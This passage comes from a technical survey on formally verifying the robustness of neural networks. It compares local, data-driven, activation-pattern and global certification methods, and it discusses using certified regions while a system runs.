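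Neither of two possible ratios reliably shows how much of the typical cluster's radius the solver verified. Dividing 0.847 by 1.503 gives 56 per cent, and using e in place of the corner distance gives 11 per cent. Measuring to the corner makes the verified part look larger, measuring over the parent's points makes it look smaller, and the two means alone are not enough to tell how far these errors cancel. Anyone with the clusters could settle this by recalculating the original radii from each cluster's own points.

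The printed density formula is also the inverse of DeepSafe's, because the takeover study's code divides the radius by the number of points instead of the number of points by the radius. For a cluster of 20 points with a radius of 2, DeepSafe's formula gives 10 and the printed formula gives 0.1. For a cluster of 20 points with a radius of 4, they give 5 and 0.2. Sorting from highest to lowest would therefore put the compact cluster first under DeepSafe's formula and the sparse one first under the printed formula.

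This probably did little harm here. Sorting the printed values in ascending order gives exactly DeepSafe's order, and the order would not change the averages once the solver has searched all 5,654 regions. The order would matter to someone who reused the code and stopped after the first hundred clusters, expecting them to be the densest. Again, the researchers may have run a corrected version.

### Why a centroid might allow a larger region

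Grese and Pasareanu's guidance is more cautious than the study's conclusion. They write that they "intuitively" expect data-driven regions to be larger than local ones, because the regions come from several inputs with the same label. Clustering can enlarge a certified region only by leading to a better centre. The certified radius depends on where the network's output label changes, and the solver would find the same radius around that centre if an engineer had picked it at random.

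There is a good argument that the radius at a cluster's centroid is often at least the average of its members' local radii. The set of inputs that the network gives a certain label is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. Suppose a convex set contains a box with half-width 1 around input A and a box with half-width 3 around input B. Every point in the box with half-width 2 around the midpoint of A and B is halfway between a point in A's box and a point in B's box, so it is also in the set. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. The centroid's radius is therefore at least the average if the set is convex and the network labels every member of the cluster correctly.

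The radius around a centroid can be much larger than the local radii around the recorded inputs. On a line where the network gives one label only between 0 and 10, inputs at 1, 2 and 9 have local radii of 1, 2 and 1, while their centroid, at 4, has a radius of 4. This happens because recorded inputs near the edges have small radii, but their average lies closer to the middle.

The argument fails if the set is not convex, and neural networks need not produce convex sets. If a network labels inputs below −2 and above 2 "slow" and those in between "fast", two slow inputs at −5 and 5 each have a local radius of 3, but their centroid at 0 gets the label "fast". In the takeover study, the network gave the wrong label to 484 centroids, at least some of which may be cases of this kind. Other centroids may have the right label but lie close to a boundary, and their clusters would then remain in the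 results with a small radius.

The selection of clusters also favours the data-driven average. The study left out clusters with fewer than ten points and those with mislabelled centroids. Small clusters are more common near boundaries, where radii are short. A sample of recorded inputs drawn from the whole dataset would still include points from both groups. The average radius at the 5,654 remaining centroids could easily be higher than in such a sample, even if centroids had no advantage over recorded inputs.

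It is reasonable to expect larger regions, and for convex sets one can prove that they are larger on average. The published radii cannot confirm this for this network, because they were measured on two different scales and for two different selections of inputs.

### Fewer inputs than what?

Every tested cluster has at least ten points, so the 5,654 regions represent at least 56,540 data points. Checking locally around each point would mean testing at least ten times as many inputs. If each check took the same 3.38 minutes, the computing would take at least 133 days instead of 13. On this reading, the claim of testing fewer inputs is correct.

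But an engineer does not have to run a local check on every point. Checking a sample of 300 recorded inputs means testing far fewer than 5,654, and the sample can support a statistical claim about drivers in general, although it certifies only 300 small boxes. The data-driven method requires a minimum amount of work because the data determine the number of clusters. The claim that it tests fewer inputs therefore holds only against a thorough local analysis.

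The space certified per input depends heavily on how it is measured. In 25 dimensions, a box 10 per cent wider in every dimension has about ten times the volume. Ten non-overlapping local boxes with a half-width of about 0.154, one around each of a cluster's ten inputs, would together have about the same volume as one box with a half-width of 0.169 around the centroid. If the local boxes were any smaller, the single centroid test would certify more volume than the ten local tests.

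The result could be the opposite if the methods were compared by how many data points they cover. Ten successful local checks always cover at least their own ten data points, but the box around the centroid might contain all ten or none. The method that certifies the most volume per tested input could therefore leave most of the observed drivers outside its proofs, and we can't tell from the study's 88 per cent figure how often this happens.

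Running more queries also does not necessarily certify more of the input space. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues later used Marabou on a network that parks a simulated car, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. They took three data points from successful parking episodes and ran 1,000 iterations for each test with noise added to the lidar signal. These runs estimate how often noise leads to a dangerous output. They leave proofs over ranges of inputs to future work, so the 1,000 runs do not certify a region around the original data point. They cite the takeover study as a detailed use case for local robustness and sensitivity analysis but do not use its comparison with data-driven regions.

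### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

The verification competition offers part of a design for a direct comparison, because it fixes everything except the tool, so differences in results come from the tool. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, each instance fixes the network, the property and the time limit, and the tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks and allow for it in the time limit.

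A comparison of local and data-driven checks would keep the solver the same and change the centres. For each cluster, an engineer could search for the radius around the centroid, a randomly chosen member and the member closest to the centroid. All the searches would use the same box-shaped region, four wrong labels, starting range, precision and time limit per query. Because all three centres come from one cluster, easy and difficult parts of the input space would affect them equally.

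The result for the random member is what an ordinary local check would have found. If the centroid's half-width is usually larger than the random member's, the choice of centre has helped. Comparing the centroid with the member closest to it tests whether a recorded input near the middle works as well as the mean. The recorded input has the advantage of describing a situation that really occurred, and its box is certain to contain at least one data point.

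Such an experiment could use a random sample of 300 of the 5,654 clusters, which would take about 17 hours for the centroids at the study's average speed and perhaps two days for all three centres. The sample should come from all the clusters, including the small ones that the study left out and those with mislabelled centroids, which would count as zero. Otherwise the result would apply only to the parts of the input space where the method already looks best. A targeted query at the same centres, such as one excluding the slowest label where the correct one is the fastest, would show separately how much the weaker property adds.

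The methods should also be held to the same rules for borderline counterexamples. The 2026 competition stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the stated region because a property that holds in that region may fail in a slightly larger one. In a radius search, a loose rule would stop some searches too early. Each counterexample should lie within the limits of the box, with no tolerance, and the original network should produce the wrong label when run on it.

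The comparison should fix the total computing time, including clustering, as well as the time per query. Testing fewer inputs is an advantage only if the searches are not correspondingly slower. When that time runs out, the comparison would count how many fresh data points lie in each method's proved boxes.

Even then, the result would hold for only one kind of change to the input. For two small networks that read speed-limit signs, Paterson and colleagues calculated both the smallest L-infinity change and the smallest amount of haze that caused an error. On one image, model B withstood a larger L-infinity change than model A (0.006 against 0.002) but less haze (0.525 against 0.623, on a scale from 0 to 1). On four other images, the two models had equal L-infinity results but different haze results. A box with the same half-width for all 25 features may likewise be a poor model of how drivers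 differ, since some features could vary widely from one moment to the next while others hardly change. Using the simulator data to set a separate width for each feature would make the regions more realistic, but both methods would have to use the same set of widths.

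## Which other methods certify more with fewer queries?

Local, targeted and data-driven checks all start from a point and a distance, so an engineer can certify more only by adding points or proving larger distances. Some newer methods avoid this limit by defining a region according to how the network responds to an input, or by proving a single statement about the whole input domain. Others keep the usual neighbourhoods and save time by verifying several of them together.

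### Regions defined by the network's response

A trained network often processes two images of the same digit similarly, even if their pixels differ greatly. Geng and colleagues rely on this similarity in the activation patterns described in the section on coverage. At 99 per cent agreement, a pattern fixes every ReLU that is on, or is off, for at least 99 per cent of a digit's training images and leaves the others free. A verifier then has to prove that no input following the pattern gets another label.

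Their smallest example has six ReLUs and 20 training points, ten of them green. For all ten green points, ReLUs 1, 4 and 6 are active and ReLUs 3 and 5 are inactive. ReLU 2 is active for only two of the ten, so the green pattern leaves it free and fixes the other five.

If a pattern fixes all six ReLUs, the network is linear for every input that follows it, and those inputs form one flat-sided region. With ReLU 2 free, the green region joins two such pieces. In principle, an engineer could assemble the exact region that the network labels green by checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. This is feasible for six ReLUs, which have 64 combinations, but not for hundreds. A pattern certifies part of that region without checking them all.

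A pattern also makes the query easier, because the solver does not have to split the ReLUs that the pattern fixes. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pattern for the digit 0 fixes 751 ReLUs in an MNIST network with four layers of 256. That leaves the solver at most 273 to split, so it can handle a region with no distance limit.

This method doesn't require anyone to choose test points. It passes the training images through the network once and forms one region for each of the ten digits, so it needs at most 90 pairwise queries. By comparison, DeepSafe's clustering of the same images produced 7,553 centres.

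The 84 per cent coverage that Geng and colleagues reported in 2022 is for the digit 1, where 959 of the 1,135 test images follow the proved pattern. Those 959 images are about 10 per cent of the whole MNIST test set.

### What the patterns leave out

An activation pattern comes from the same network that is being verified. If the network misclassifies an altered image of a 1 as an 8, the image will usually produce a different pattern, so it falls outside the region and cannot disprove the claim. The proof guarantees that the network classifies an input as a 1 whenever it processes that input the way it processes most 1s. This covers infinitely many inputs, but nobody can tell from an image alone whether the guarantee applies to it.

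Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST inputs from the 2021 verification competition, each with a known counterexample within an L-infinity distance of 0.05. When they also required every input in the neighbourhood to follow the digit's pattern, Marabou proved all seven cases at 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. The counterexamples still exist, but the new query excludes them, so these proofs do not show that the network became more robust.

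Their largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2,568 ReLUs, gave a similar result. At a distance of 0.12, ten times the bound used in the competition, they proved three of seven cases, each against one wrong label. They note that this box has 10^3,072 times the volume of the competition's box, but each proof covers only the part that follows the pattern, and they did not measure its size.

The level of agreement affects safety as well as coverage. With 100 per cent agreement, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, an input that follows both digits' patterns. The network gives such an input only one label, so at least one pattern in every pair is unsafe, and at most one of the ten patterns can be safe. With 99 per cent agreement, they proved that no input can follow two digits' patterns at once.

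A safe pattern does not guarantee correct answers. In 24 cases, a test image follows another digit's pattern, and if the 99 per cent patterns are all safe, the network's answer disagrees with the dataset in every one of these cases. Geng and colleagues show some images that a person could read as either digit, so some of the dataset's labels may be wrong.

Patterns are also specific to one network because, unlike DeepSafe's clusters, they refer to individual units. The engineer therefore has to recompute them after retraining. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this by deriving specifications from reference algorithms for the same task. These specifications can apply to several networks, and an expert can check whether they make sense. However, the approach requires a suitable reference algorithm, and nobody has one for recognising handwritten digits.

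### Larger regions from shorter patterns

The original patterns include many units that are unnecessary for the proof. Each one shrinks the region, so Geng and colleagues looked for shorter patterns in their 2024 paper. Their simplest algorithm removes one unit at a time and uses Marabou to check whether the proof still works. It restores the unit if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes.

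They also tried two faster algorithms. One removes random samples of units, and the other uses adversarial examples to guess which units are essential before it calls the verifier. For the digit 0 they report:

| Algorithm | Units in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 covered | Estimated volume, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% | 1 |
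| Remove units one at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% | 10^8 |
| Remove random samples | 532 | 33 | 93.0% | 10^5 |
| Guess from adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% | 10^2 |

Removing random samples looks like the best compromise. It gains most of the coverage with 33 calls, while the one-at-a-time search could take up to 63 hours for a single digit if every call ran to its time limit. Both methods use few queries for a region that contains nearly all the test images of a 0.

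The rise in test coverage from 71.5 to 98.8 per cent is much better evidence of a useful gain than the volume figures are. To estimate a region's volume, Geng and colleagues start from a training image near its middle, change each pixel separately until the image no longer follows the pattern, and multiply the resulting widths. This treats the region as a box, but an image may stop following the pattern after much smaller changes if several pixels change together. And in 784 dimensions, making each side of a box only 2.4 per cent longer makes its volume 10^8 times as large.

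For the original method, the 2022 paper reports 84 per cent coverage for the digit 1, while the 2024 paper reports 70 per cent for the same kind of pattern. It is therefore safest to judge the gains using only the 2024 paper's figures, in which the shortest pattern for the digit 1 covers 98.6 per cent.

The 2024 paper also compares patterns with local boxes on ACAS Xu, for head-on encounters in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". It measures how much of the region where the advice is "weak left" each method certifies:

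| Method | Share of the "weak left" region certified |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One common pattern for the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary units removed | 32.43% |

With the same three points, the common pattern certifies about 2.5 times as much as the boxes. The last two patterns use data from the entire region, so comparing them with three boxes is less fair. An engineer could add more boxes, which is practical for a network with five inputs. Even the best pattern leaves two thirds of the region uncertified.

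Geng and colleagues could not verify patterns for VGG-19, a large image network, even though they considered only the 8,192 units in its fully connected layers. They instead estimated the patterns from adversarial examples, and each pattern covered about 40 per cent of its class's training images. The patterns excluded every adversarial image that two standard attacks produced from those images. This is encouraging, but the test used only two attacks, and neither was designed to imitate the patterns. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes this line of work in terms of the original and minimal patterns.

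### Regions made of realistic inputs

Activation patterns don't restrict what an input looks like, so their regions can include meaningless images. A generative model, which is a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image such as a handwritten digit, can exclude most of these. An engineer can connect its output to the classifier's input and verify the two as one network over a range of values for the random numbers.

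This greatly reduces the number of dimensions. Suppose the generative model takes ten numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing that space into boxes of width 0.2 gives 5^10 boxes, or about 9.8 million, compared with about 10^548 for the pixels of an MNIST image. If the proofs succeed for all the boxes, they cover every image the model can produce.

The method has its own drawbacks. The generative model adds its ReLUs to each query. The images generated from a box of random numbers also may not all share one true label, because a 4 may gradually turn into a 9 within the box. The images that ten numbers can produce form a surface with no volume in the 784-dimensional pixel space, so a photograph with slight noise lies outside it. To cover noise, the query must also allow each pixel to vary around the generated image, which makes it harder to solve.

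The method uses a learned generative model in place of the missing formal description of realistic inputs. That model may be wrong, and the guarantee is only as representative as the model. If the model never produces a 7 with a crossbar, the proofs don't cover such 7s.

### Verifying neighbourhoods together

Most engineers who run local checks want results for a whole test set, where many inputs are similar. BaVerLy, a tool by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, takes advantage of this similarity by verifying small groups of neighbourhoods together.

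BaVerLy analyses each neighbourhood separately through the early layers and joins them at a later one. Joining them at the input would not work well, because a region large enough to contain several MNIST images also contains many images outside all of their neighbourhoods, and some of these may get a wrong label. By the later layer, the network has usually discarded some of the differences between images of the same class, so the joined region contains fewer unwanted points.

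The choice of inputs affects how hard the joint query is to solve. Suppose the input to some ReLU ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 in one neighbourhood and from 0.2 to 0.7 in another. The ReLU is active in both, so it remains active when BaVerLy joins them. Adding a third neighbourhood with a range of −0.6 to −0.1 widens the combined range to −0.6 to 0.7, so the solver may have to split a ReLU that was fixed in every separate query. BaVerLy therefore groups inputs that activate similar sets of ReLUs.

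If the joint proof succeeds, every neighbourhood in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one neighbourhood that may be responsible. BaVerLy checks that one on its own and continues with the rest, reusing what it has already computed. It also learns from earlier groups how many inputs to combine.

On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the inputs one by one. The largest speedup was 4.1 times, which cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6. BaVerLy was 2.5 times as fast when it learned the group size as when it didn't, so a poorly chosen group size can cancel the benefit.

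BaVerLy is a complete verifier, so with enough time it reaches the same verdict for each neighbourhood as a separate complete check would. It certifies the same space for the same inputs, but faster. At 2.3 times the speed, an engineer can run 690 local checks in the time that 300 would otherwise take. If all 690 succeed, the statistical claim covers about 99.6 per cent of the distribution instead of 99 per cent, with the same 95 per cent confidence.

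An older technique, shared certificates, reuses earlier proofs to verify new inputs. As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe it, the method verifies thousands of neighbourhoods of training inputs and turns the intermediate results into templates. When a new neighbourhood reaches a layer with templates, the verifier checks whether one of them contains it, and if so, the proof is complete. Preparing the templates takes several hours, and the technique works only with incomplete verifiers, so it may leave some robust inputs undecided.

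### Fewer queries for changes to a few pixels

A different kind of sharing helps when an attacker can change only a few pixels but can give them any brightness. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and so 306,936 pairs of pixels. To prove that changing any two pixels leaves the label unchanged, an engineer could run one query for each pair, but a single query that lets eight pixels vary at once covers all 28 pairs among them.

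The engineer could divide the image into 196 groups of four pixels and run one query for each pair of groups. That takes 19,110 queries, each covering a set of eight pixels, and any two pixels appear together in at least one set. This collection is a covering design, a family of larger sets that together contain every smaller set of a given size. Any such design with sets of eight needs at least 10,962 of them, because the image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and each set contains only 28.

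Larger sets reduce the number of queries further but make each proof harder. With 28 groups of 28 pixels, such as the image's rows, 378 queries cover every pair of pixels. But each query lets the attacker redraw two whole rows, which may well change the digit. A counterexample that alters 20 pixels does not disprove robustness to two-pixel changes, so the engineer would have to divide that set and try again.

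A covering design reduces the number of queries around one image but doesn't reduce the number of images. Even if every query succeeds, the engineer learns only about changes to a few pixels of that image. The larger sets also certify some additional inputs, because all eight pixels in a set may change, but these inputs are still variations of the same image.

### Why global robustness needs a confidence threshold

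No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition of global robustness, which requires any two inputs in the domain within distance ε of each other to get the same label. If a network labels some inputs 1 and others 7, any path between them must cross a boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

These boundaries have to exist, so the definition needs an exception for inputs near them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen base theirs on the confidence margin between the two best scores. For a given label and a margin δ, their definition says:

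if the margin at x is at least δ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then x′ gets the same label as x.

The margin is zero at a boundary, so the condition excludes inputs on it. The aim is to find the smallest δ for which the statement is true.

For example, the driver-reaction network from the section on targeted checks has scores of 3 for "fast", 2 + x1 for "medium" and x1 + x2 for "slow". If each input can change by up to 0.1, the score for "medium" can rise by up to 0.1 and the score for "slow" by up to 0.2. Every "fast" input with a margin above 0.2 therefore keeps its label. The threshold can't be smaller, because the margin at (0.5, 2.3) is exactly 0.2 and raising both inputs by 0.1 produces a tie between "fast" and "slow".

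Global robustness also has a targeted version, which only requires that x′ never gets one particular wrong label. In this example, a margin above 0.1 is enough to rule out "medium", while ruling out "slow" takes a margin above 0.2. The threshold for ruling out all wrong labels is the largest of the targeted thresholds.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen analyzed how blackening a five-by-five square near the middle of an image affects one of their MNIST networks. If the network classified the original image as a 5 with a margin above 2, the change could never make it classify the image as a 4. Ruling out a 0 required a margin of 13. An engineer who cares about only one of these mistakes can therefore cover many more inputs with a threshold specific to that mistake.

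In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) instead measure confidence with the softmax function. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence. If the confidence is above 0.9, the top score exceeds every other score by more than ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

Their definition has two versions. The asymmetric version requires that if the network has high confidence in its label for x, every nearby input gets the same label. The symmetric version allows the label to change as long as the network has low confidence in the new one. In their example, the network recognises a picture of a dog with 95 per cent confidence and calls an altered copy a cat with 60 per cent confidence. This fails the asymmetric version but passes the symmetric one if the threshold is 80 per cent, because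 a cautious system would reject the answer "cat".

The permitted change can be almost twice as large under the symmetric version as under the asymmetric one. For example, a network with one input x and two labels, whose scores are x and 0, has a confidence of at least 0.75 when x is at least 1.1 or at most −1.1. Under the asymmetric version, an input of 1.1 must not change label, so the permitted change has to be smaller than 1.1. Under the symmetric version, only pairs of confident inputs with different labels matter. These are at least 2.2 apart, so the permitted change only has to be smaller than 2.2.

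### The cost of comparing two inputs

A local query fixes one input and searches for another near it, while a global query has to search for both. The usual approach is to give the solver two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, and require the two inputs to be close. For an ACAS Xu network, this doubles the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600. Since x can be anywhere in the domain, few of the ReLUs are certain to be always active or always inactive.

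Analysing the copies separately also ignores how close their inputs are. Suppose a unit computes 2x, where x lies between 0 and 1 in each copy and differs between the copies by at most 0.1. Each copy's output can be anything from 0 to 2, so subtracting the two ranges gives a maximum difference of 2, when the true maximum is 0.2. In a deep network, these errors accumulate until the bounds are too loose to prove anything.

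Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen deal with this by adding facts about how the copies are related. For example, if the change blackens some pixels, no pixel in the altered image is brighter than in the original, so the value of a unit that gives positive weights to those pixels cannot increase. Their tool, VHAGaR, passes such relations from layer to layer, so the solver can discard combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that break them.

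VHAGaR also runs an attack that starts from many images at once and looks for the most confident input that a permitted change can relabel. This gives a lower bound on the threshold, while the solver computes an upper bound. An engineer can stop the solver at any time and use the upper bound as a valid threshold. Together, the relations and the attack made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast as its basic version.

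Athavale and colleagues track the difference between the copies directly, using zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and several directions, with a number between −1 and 1 controlling how far to move in each direction. If x and x′ lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1, the method writes them as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared number a moves both inputs through the domain together, and b and c move them slightly apart. The difference is 0.05b − 0.05c, which is never more than 0.1.

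The method passes both inputs and their difference through the network together. Where a ReLU could be either active or inactive, it uses a slightly enlarged zonotope. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the range of a, b or c in half and tries again. Simply splitting the input range would be unsafe, because the check would miss pairs with x in one half and x′ in the other.

### How large a network can global verifiers handle?

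VHAGaR handled networks with 20 to 2,077 units. It was about 131 times as fast as a version of Marabou that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted to the same task. They ran VHAGaR separately for each pair of original and target labels, with a three-hour limit. The threshold in the table below is the average over these pairs, as a percentage of the largest margin the network can produce for any input. Where VHAGaR did not find the exact value, the table gives its lower and upper bounds.

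| MNIST network | Permitted change | Threshold | Largest margin in the dataset | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 minutes |
| 550 units | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 minutes |
| 2,077 units | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 minutes |
| 2,077 units | A five-by-five square in the corner turns black | 2% | 42% | 1.8 minutes |
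| 2,077 units | Rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 42% | 1.6 minutes |

The number of units does not reliably predict solving time. VHAGaR took five minutes per pair on the network with 2,077 units, but for the same change it could not finish in three hours on the 550-unit network. Ten digits have 90 pairs, so VHAGaR would need about seven hours to compute every threshold for the larger network if it solved the pairs one after another.

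The comparison with the dataset matters more than the speed. For the 100-unit network, the average threshold is above the largest margin of any MNIST image, so for a typical pair of digits the proof covers no image in the dataset. The same is true of rotation in the largest network. These proofs still hold for the whole domain. The thresholds are high partly because they have to exclude every vulnerable input, including meaningless ones. A local check around a real image could still succeed.

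For the blackened corner, the threshold is only 2 per cent, so the proof probably covers most of the dataset. One such global result can replace thousands of local checks.

The first verifier for softmax-based global robustness, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, was limited to much smaller networks. Athavale and colleagues say that its evaluation included at most 15 ReLUs. It runs Marabou on two copies and approximates softmax with straight lines, and for networks with five labels the approximation can be wrong by up to 0.40. This produced false counterexamples when they tried it on larger networks. Their new tool, TwoSafe, gave these results with a limit of two hours:

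| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Permitted change | Confidence threshold | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 seconds | 38 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 seconds | 6,355 seconds |
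| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 seconds |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

TwoSafe proved the property wherever the table gives a time. Its most impressive proof is for the activity network, because it covers the full input range, from −1 to 1 in all 561 dimensions. Filling that space would take 10^1,122 local boxes with a half-width of 0.01. However, this network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. The CERN network has less than a sixth as many ReLUs, yet TwoSafe could not verify it at a threshold of 0.7.

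TwoSafe improves on the 2024 softmax verifier, but VHAGaR had already handled a network with four times as many units as TwoSafe's largest. However, VHAGaR verifies a different property and searches for the best threshold instead of checking a given one.

The ACAS Xu proof, though called global, covers only narrow ranges of distance and both speeds. If each normalised input has a full range of length 1, the verified box fills about 0.02 per cent of the domain. That is less than half the volume of the single DeepSafe region described earlier, although the two proofs establish different properties.

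### Low confidence and wrong answers

A global proof gives no guarantee for inputs on which the network's confidence is below the threshold. An engineer can estimate the proof's probability coverage, the share of inputs with confidence above the threshold, by running the network on a fresh sample, without a solver. If the network's confidence rarely exceeds 0.9, a proof with a threshold of 0.99 may cover almost none of the inputs the network receives in use.

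If the network never reaches the confidence threshold in the domain, the proof is true but applies to no inputs. Athavale and colleagues checked for this by looking for at least one input that reaches the threshold in each benchmark. They found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu result may apply to no inputs. For the other networks, finding one shows that the proof applies to some inputs, but not that such inputs are common.

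The symmetric version also depends on what the system does with uncertain answers. An attacker may still be able to change a confident "dog" into a low-confidence "cat". If the system sends low-confidence answers to a person, the attacker can cause delays but not a confident mistake. If it acts on the top label regardless of confidence, the symmetric guarantee does not prevent the error.

The proof shows that confident answers are stable, but those answers can be wrong. A network that always advises "clear of conflict" with 99.9 per cent confidence satisfies both versions for any permitted change, yet it would be useless for avoiding collisions. An engineer still needs labelled data or expert review to find out whether the answers are right.

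## Can certified regions be used while a system runs?

A running system can get a guarantee for a new sensor input by checking whether it lies in a stored certified region or by verifying its neighbourhood when it arrives. The stored-region check is almost instant but gives no guarantee for inputs outside those regions. Live verification can be tried on any input but may not finish before the system has to act.

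### Looking up a live input

Grese and Pasareanu suggest a lookup for the network that predicts how quickly a driver will take over. The system stores the centre, size and label of every certified region. It measures each new input's distance to every centre. If the input lies inside a region, the system checks that the network's prediction matches the region's label.

The takeover study has 5,654 boxes and 25 features, so this takes at most about 141,000 comparisons, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a millisecond. The list takes up little more than a megabyte.

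The label comparison should never fail, because a network that gives the label "fast" throughout a region also gives it to any live input in that region. A mismatch therefore points to a fault. Perhaps someone retrained the network without repeating the proofs, or the system scales its features differently from the verifier. Engineers can run a similar test before deployment by checking that no two certified regions with different labels overlap.

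The lookup must also use the shape that the solver checked. One of DeepSafe's proved ACAS Xu regions is a diamond with an L1 radius of 0.28. A live input that differs from the region's centroid by 0.1 in each of the five values is at a straight-line distance of only 0.22, so a lookup that uses straight-line distance would accept it. But its L1 distance is 0.5, so the proof does not cover it. For the takeover network, the system has to compare each feature's distance from the box's center with the box's half-width, because the published "verified radius" is the distance from the center to a corner.

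The share of live inputs that a lookup can answer is the list's probability coverage. This share would be close to zero if the list held neighbourhoods of training images, so the method is better suited to networks whose inputs are a few physical measurements.

### What the answer means

The system already has the network's answer for the live input, so a proof that the label is constant across a region only adds information about the region's other inputs. This is useful if the sensors are slightly wrong. But if the live input is near the edge of the region, the proof may not cover inputs right beside it.

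Suppose each feature of a driver's data can be off by up to 0.017. A box with a half-width of 0.169, about the average in the takeover study, is then certain to contain the true values only if every measured value is within 0.152 of the centre. That smaller box has about 7 per cent of the original volume, so allowing for even a modest sensor error could leave far fewer inputs with a guarantee.

The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct, so the lookup accepts a wrong prediction if the network makes the same mistake throughout the region.

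### Verifying the live input itself

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking each input as the system runs and rejecting it if the verifier cannot prove local robustness within a fixed distance. The method is based on the observation that correctly classified inputs tend to have larger certified radii than misclassified or adversarial ones. On one convolutional MNIST network, the average radius was 0.0175 for correctly classified images, 0.0064 for misclassified ones and at most 0.0055 for each of four sets of adversarial images.

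They tested several distances on that network, using 100 random images of each kind. FGSM is an attack that takes one step along the network's gradient, and C&W is a slower attack that looks for the smallest change that works:

| L-infinity distance to prove | Correctly classified images rejected | Misclassified images rejected | FGSM images rejected | C&W images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 48% | 59% | 89% |
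| 0.010 | 4% | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.012 | 7% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.016 | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a distance of 0.010, 96 per cent of the correctly classified images and 20 per cent of the misclassified ones received a guarantee. A network can therefore be provably stable around a wrong answer.

The network misclassified 138 of the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 98.62 per cent. If the rates in the table hold for the whole test set, the check at 0.010 would reject about 505 images, nearly four fifths of them correctly classified. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise to about 99.7 per cent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the system does with a rejected input. A sorting machine can easily pass it to a person, but a car has to act immediately.

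Speed was the main obstacle to using a complete verifier. On a network with about 100 units, a complete check took 11 seconds on average. An incomplete verifier took about 0.24 seconds on the same network, but the non-zero radii it proved were between 44 and 100 per cent of the exact ones, so it may reject some inputs that a complete verifier would accept. For the convolutional network in the table, Liu and colleagues could not find exact radii even after several days of computation, while each incomplete check took about 0.23 seconds.

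The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. The network was only 74 per cent accurate, a check took 1.7 seconds, and the average certified radius was 0.0017 both for correctly classified images and for one set of FGSM images. No threshold could separate those two groups well.

These times come from a desktop processor in 2020, without a graphics processor, so they are not a guide to current speeds, but they illustrate how tight a deadline can be. A car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres in 0.23 seconds and more than 180 metres in 11 seconds. The takeover study's average time suggests roughly five seconds per query, so ruling out four wrong labels one after another would take about 20 seconds. An engineer would have to run the queries in parallel, use an incomplete verifier, or set a time limit and treat every timeout as "no guarantee".

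An attacker who knows about the check can also look for adversarial inputs that pass it. Liu and colleagues believe that such inputs are hard to find for an accurate network, but they did not test an attack designed to find them. They also suggested testing whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. The radii of correctly classified inputs appeared to do so for 25 of the networks they trained, but not for nine others. This distribution test requires a radius search for every input. In their experiment, an input could pass on either the radius threshold or the distribution test. When they mixed valid and adversarial inputs at random, the distribution test let through adversarial inputs that the threshold alone would have rejected.

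### Doing the expensive part in advance

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe a check that works on any live input without running a solver. Before deployment, their program computes a Lipschitz bound for each pair of labels, which limits how fast the difference between the two scores can change as the input changes. For a live input x with top label c, the program certifies robustness within an L2 distance r if

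f_c(x) − f_t(x) > r × L_ct

for every wrong label t, where L_ct is the bound for that pair. A network with ten labels needs only nine such comparisons after it has computed its scores.

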